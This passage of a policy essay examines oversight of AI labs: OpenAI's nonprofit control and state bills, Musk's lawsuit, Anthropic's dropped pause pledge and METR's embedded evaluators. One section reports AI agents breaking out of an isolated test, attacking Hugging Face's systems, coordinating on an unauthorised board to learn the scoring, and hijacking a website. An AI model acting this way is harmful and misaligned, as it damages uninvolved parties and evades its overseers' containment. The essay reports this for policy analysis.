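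The safety committee can halt a release, a power that California's SB 53 gives no one. This power applies to OpenAI regardless of its revenue or training computation. But the nonprofit's directors exercise it, and most of them may also sit on the company's board. The state can sue OpenAI for breaking the agreement, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

Critics doubted that the nonprofit would use its powers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, called its control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board did try once, in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. He returned within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. This supports Weissman's broader point, since a board with legal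 authority still has little power if the staff can leave and take the lab's value with them.

Charity law would also apply to Ai2, but it is limited as AI oversight because it protects a charity's purpose and assets. Officials usually look closely at a charity only when it wants to sell assets or change its structure. A regulator would need another law to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon. If a lab's founding documents committed it to publishing, an attorney general might even have grounds to object when the lab withheld something.

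### The founding promises in court

Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's founding promises as a donor. In *Musk v. Altman* he sought $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The trial lasted three weeks, but the jurors never got past the first question on the verdict form, which concerned timing (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026).

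Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates as August 2021 and August 2022. OpenAI's capped-profit company was more than two years old by August 2021. Musk testified that he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, while OpenAI argued that he should have known much sooner.

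The verdict shows how hard founding promises are to enforce when a lab changes gradually. A donor who sues at the first change may have suffered little harm, but waiting until the last may leave it too late to sue. The agreement with California is much easier to enforce because it sets out specific duties and names a court to hear disputes.

### A break-in during a test

OpenAI's most serious known safety failure happened before release, during a cybersecurity evaluation of AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) in July 2026. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from outside systems, but between 11 and 13 July many of them broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

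METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

The attack is strong evidence against the claim that research needs little oversight until a lab releases something. That claim depends on a model being unable to do much harm before outsiders use it. Hugging Face was not a customer and had not agreed to take part in the test. The EU's exclusion for development before release covers this stage of work.

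By September, Anthropic had also disclosed four instances of its models hacking external systems during testing, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. OpenAI officials had known about this for weeks without disclosing it, so voluntary reporting was incomplete even after the Hugging Face attack.

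OpenAI now supports a duty that would cover such cases. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wants companies to notify affected organisations promptly if a model gets past their security without permission and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or data. The duty would apply "during development or evaluation", so it wouldn't depend on release. It would fill a gap in the state laws, whose reporting duties concentrate on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk and might not cover a break-in that hurt nobody. But companies would be notifying the victim rather than a regulator, and no duty to notify would have helped before OpenAI realised that the agents were its own.

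The incident does not show that every unreleased model needs inspection. A university group testing a small model on a computer with no network connection could not have caused it. The danger came from running many capable agents with access to the outside world. A nonprofit could create much the same conditions by downloading someone else's powerful model and testing it with internet access. A law based on training computation would probably not cover that experiment, because the nonprofit would not have trained anything. A duty to contain tests of highly capable agents would fit the risk better and would apply equally to nonprofits.

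### OpenAI's support for new rules

OpenAI's public position has changed several times since Altman asked for licensing in 2023. By March 2025, the leading AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to talking about growth and competition with China, according to Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025). That August, a year after opposing SB 1047, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom about letting federal and international safety frameworks count as compliance with state law (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI accepted in the letter that there would be rules but wanted to avoid overlapping ones.

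In April 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have shielded frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or caused over $1 billion in property damage (Fortune, 2026). A critic named Weil said developers would get near-total protection in return for "a very weak requirement". Anthropic opposed the bill. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the bill's general approach, saying it would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology (Fortune, 2026).

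OpenAI later told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the liability shield and had only been silent about it. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reported this testimony and OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315, a much stronger bill that Anthropic also backed. OpenAI's explanation is hard to fully believe, since the shield was the most valuable thing SB 3444 offered developers. But its endorsement of SB 315 was a real change, because the bill became law and OpenAI's revenue is well above the bill's $500 million threshold.

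The audit requirement in SB 315 was the first of its kind in the country, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law sets detailed rules on auditors' competence and on screening out conflicts of interest. OpenAI has accepted an audit but won't have to undergo one under this law until 2028.

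The price of an audit will matter less to OpenAI than to smaller firms. If an audit cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, but 0.05% for one with revenue of $10 billion. Giving auditors access and having their findings published could burden OpenAI more than the fee.

In July OpenAI still wanted to limit the states' role in regulating AI. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, praised the laws in California, New York and Illinois but warned of "policy creep" if states added more. He thought federal experts should conduct the highly technical reviews. Eight weeks later, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules and endorsed four more California bills. It had previously declined to support some of these bills and had lobbied against some, according to NDTV's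 *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. Lehane attributed the change to a recent jump in the models' capabilities.

OpenAI gave up fairly little by making these endorsements. All four bills had already passed the legislature, and Newsom signed two of them on the day of OpenAI's announcement. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) notes that one of the two, SB 813, creates criteria for approving independent evaluators but does not require developers to hire one. The other, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors, and covered audits must use registered auditors starting in 2029. OpenAI did not name a federal bill it would support, so nobody can yet compare its call for national rules with its response to a specific bill.

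Lehane wanted the federal duties to apply to a handful of well-resourced labs, not to startups, small developers or researchers far from the frontier. He also opposed turning safety policy into "open-weights policy by another name". Most nonprofits and open labs would be too small for such rules to cover, but an open lab at the frontier would be covered.

Critics close to the White House said instead that OpenAI and Anthropic want rules that raise smaller competitors' costs. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) similarly said that a request OpenAI made in August concerning SB 53 might prevent a catastrophe but might also hinder rivals. This suspicion is more plausible when the rivals are companies just below the frontier than when they are charities, because such rules would exempt most charities.

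### Anthropic's pause and its evaluators

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. Under this version, Anthropic would no longer pause over inadequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

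A serious argument for the change is that if one careful lab stops and the others don't, powerful AI arrives almost as soon and less careful people build it. But competitors were also close behind when Anthropic made the promise. A promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the lab, and a lab that will stop only when it is comfortably ahead is promising to stop when it has the least to lose.

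Seven months later, in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators continuous access like an employee's, and said Anthropic would do so whatever the others did. The evaluators would check that each company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive this access.

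The terms are generous by the industry's standards. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may publish their findings without approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data and details of model design. An outside team that can watch training could notice problems long before a release, at a stage that product laws tend not to cover.

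Amodei compared the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered "No", because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges wrote a month before the terms became public. They include a right to publish, which addresses part of his criticism but not the point about authority. Bank supervisors work for the state and can order a bank to change its conduct, while METR can only report what it sees, and only for as long as Anthropic lets it stay.

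Anthropic kept the promise about evaluators within five weeks. That is evidence of good faith, and letting outsiders see its secrets has some disadvantages for the company. But METR's presence doesn't by itself slow Anthropic down, as a pause would have done, and a lab may find it much easier to let outsiders observe its work than to let them stop it.

### Labs without major products

Smaller mission-driven labs have faced fewer tests. LawZero's position is the clearest, because its founder, Bengio, has repeatedly asked for strict rules. Besides calling for an agency, he signed a statement in October 2025 demanding a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. He signed as an individual, but such a ban might affect LawZero if its Scientist AI became capable enough. His support is therefore more meaningful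 than a request to regulate only companies.

Sutskever has been less specific about Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he predicted that as AI became visibly more powerful, governments and the public would want to act and rival companies would cooperate more on safety. That prediction doesn't commit his company to accepting inspectors or delaying its work.

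Ai2's policy work has concentrated on support for open research. In March 2025, its recommendations to the White House for a national AI plan favoured public investment in open models. It later accepted a $75 million federal award. American nonprofits that spend at least $1 million a year in federal awards must undergo an annual audit of how they use the money, and Ai2 will easily exceed that threshold. The audit covers spending, not model safety, but it shows that an open lab can accept outside scrutiny as a condition of a grant.

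EleutherAI has worked with a government body on the problem that makes open weights hardest to regulate. In August 2025, its researchers and the UK's AI Security Institute published *Deep Ignorance*, a study of whether removing dangerous biology information from training data makes a model harder to misuse. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, but they could still use such information if someone supplied it in a prompt. Filtering could be a practical duty for open labs, because it happens before release and its effects remain in every downloaded copy. However, EleutherAI did this work voluntarily, so it is weak evidence of how the lab would respond to an order.

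The Swiss team behind Apertus is a closer example of a small lab making a sacrifice to comply, since it gave up some training data with EU rules in mind. Most rules for frontier models still don't apply to labs of this size, which makes those rules easy for them to support.

### Commercial pressure and affordable rules

One explanation for this record is that commercial pressure changed the labs. In 2015, when it had no investors, OpenAI promised to support all regulation. It became more selective as it raised money. When it restructured in 2025, it agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic are also preparing to sell shares to the public. A long pause would threaten the income they need to meet such commitments. Under Anthropic's revised policy, its willingness to stop explicitly depends on its competitors.

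On a less flattering reading, the labs haven't changed much and have always supported rules that were easy for them to accept. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but accepted the milder Illinois law. Anthropic supports disclosure and evaluation, but its draft federal bill would make the government go to court before blocking a model. Altman's 2015 promise also fits this reading, because it required no sacrifice at the time.

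Neither explanation easily accounts for two events in September 2026. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models despite the disadvantage, and Lehane wrote that the world needs standards for when development should slow or stop. Both would be surprising if OpenAI cared only about rules it could easily follow. Still, OpenAI decided for itself when to pause and when its safeguards were good enough to resume. A public authority's order to stop, on a schedule OpenAI didn't choose, would be a harder test of its willingness to accept oversight. Fear may also explain part of the change, since OpenAI's own agents had just shown what they could do.

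No charity has trained a frontier model and then been ordered to stop, so nonprofits don't provide a decisive comparison with commercial labs. MIRI, which had no investors to satisfy, withheld its research even though doing so put it at some disadvantage. This suggests that a lab under less commercial pressure may restrain itself more readily, but MIRI was not trying to build the most capable models and had few competitors to fear.

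That leaves two companies, too few for a general conclusion, and they aren't independent cases. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and the two compete for the same customers, researchers and investors. OpenAI's history can't be used to separate the causes either, because its legal form, costs, competitors and the power of its models all changed during the same few years.
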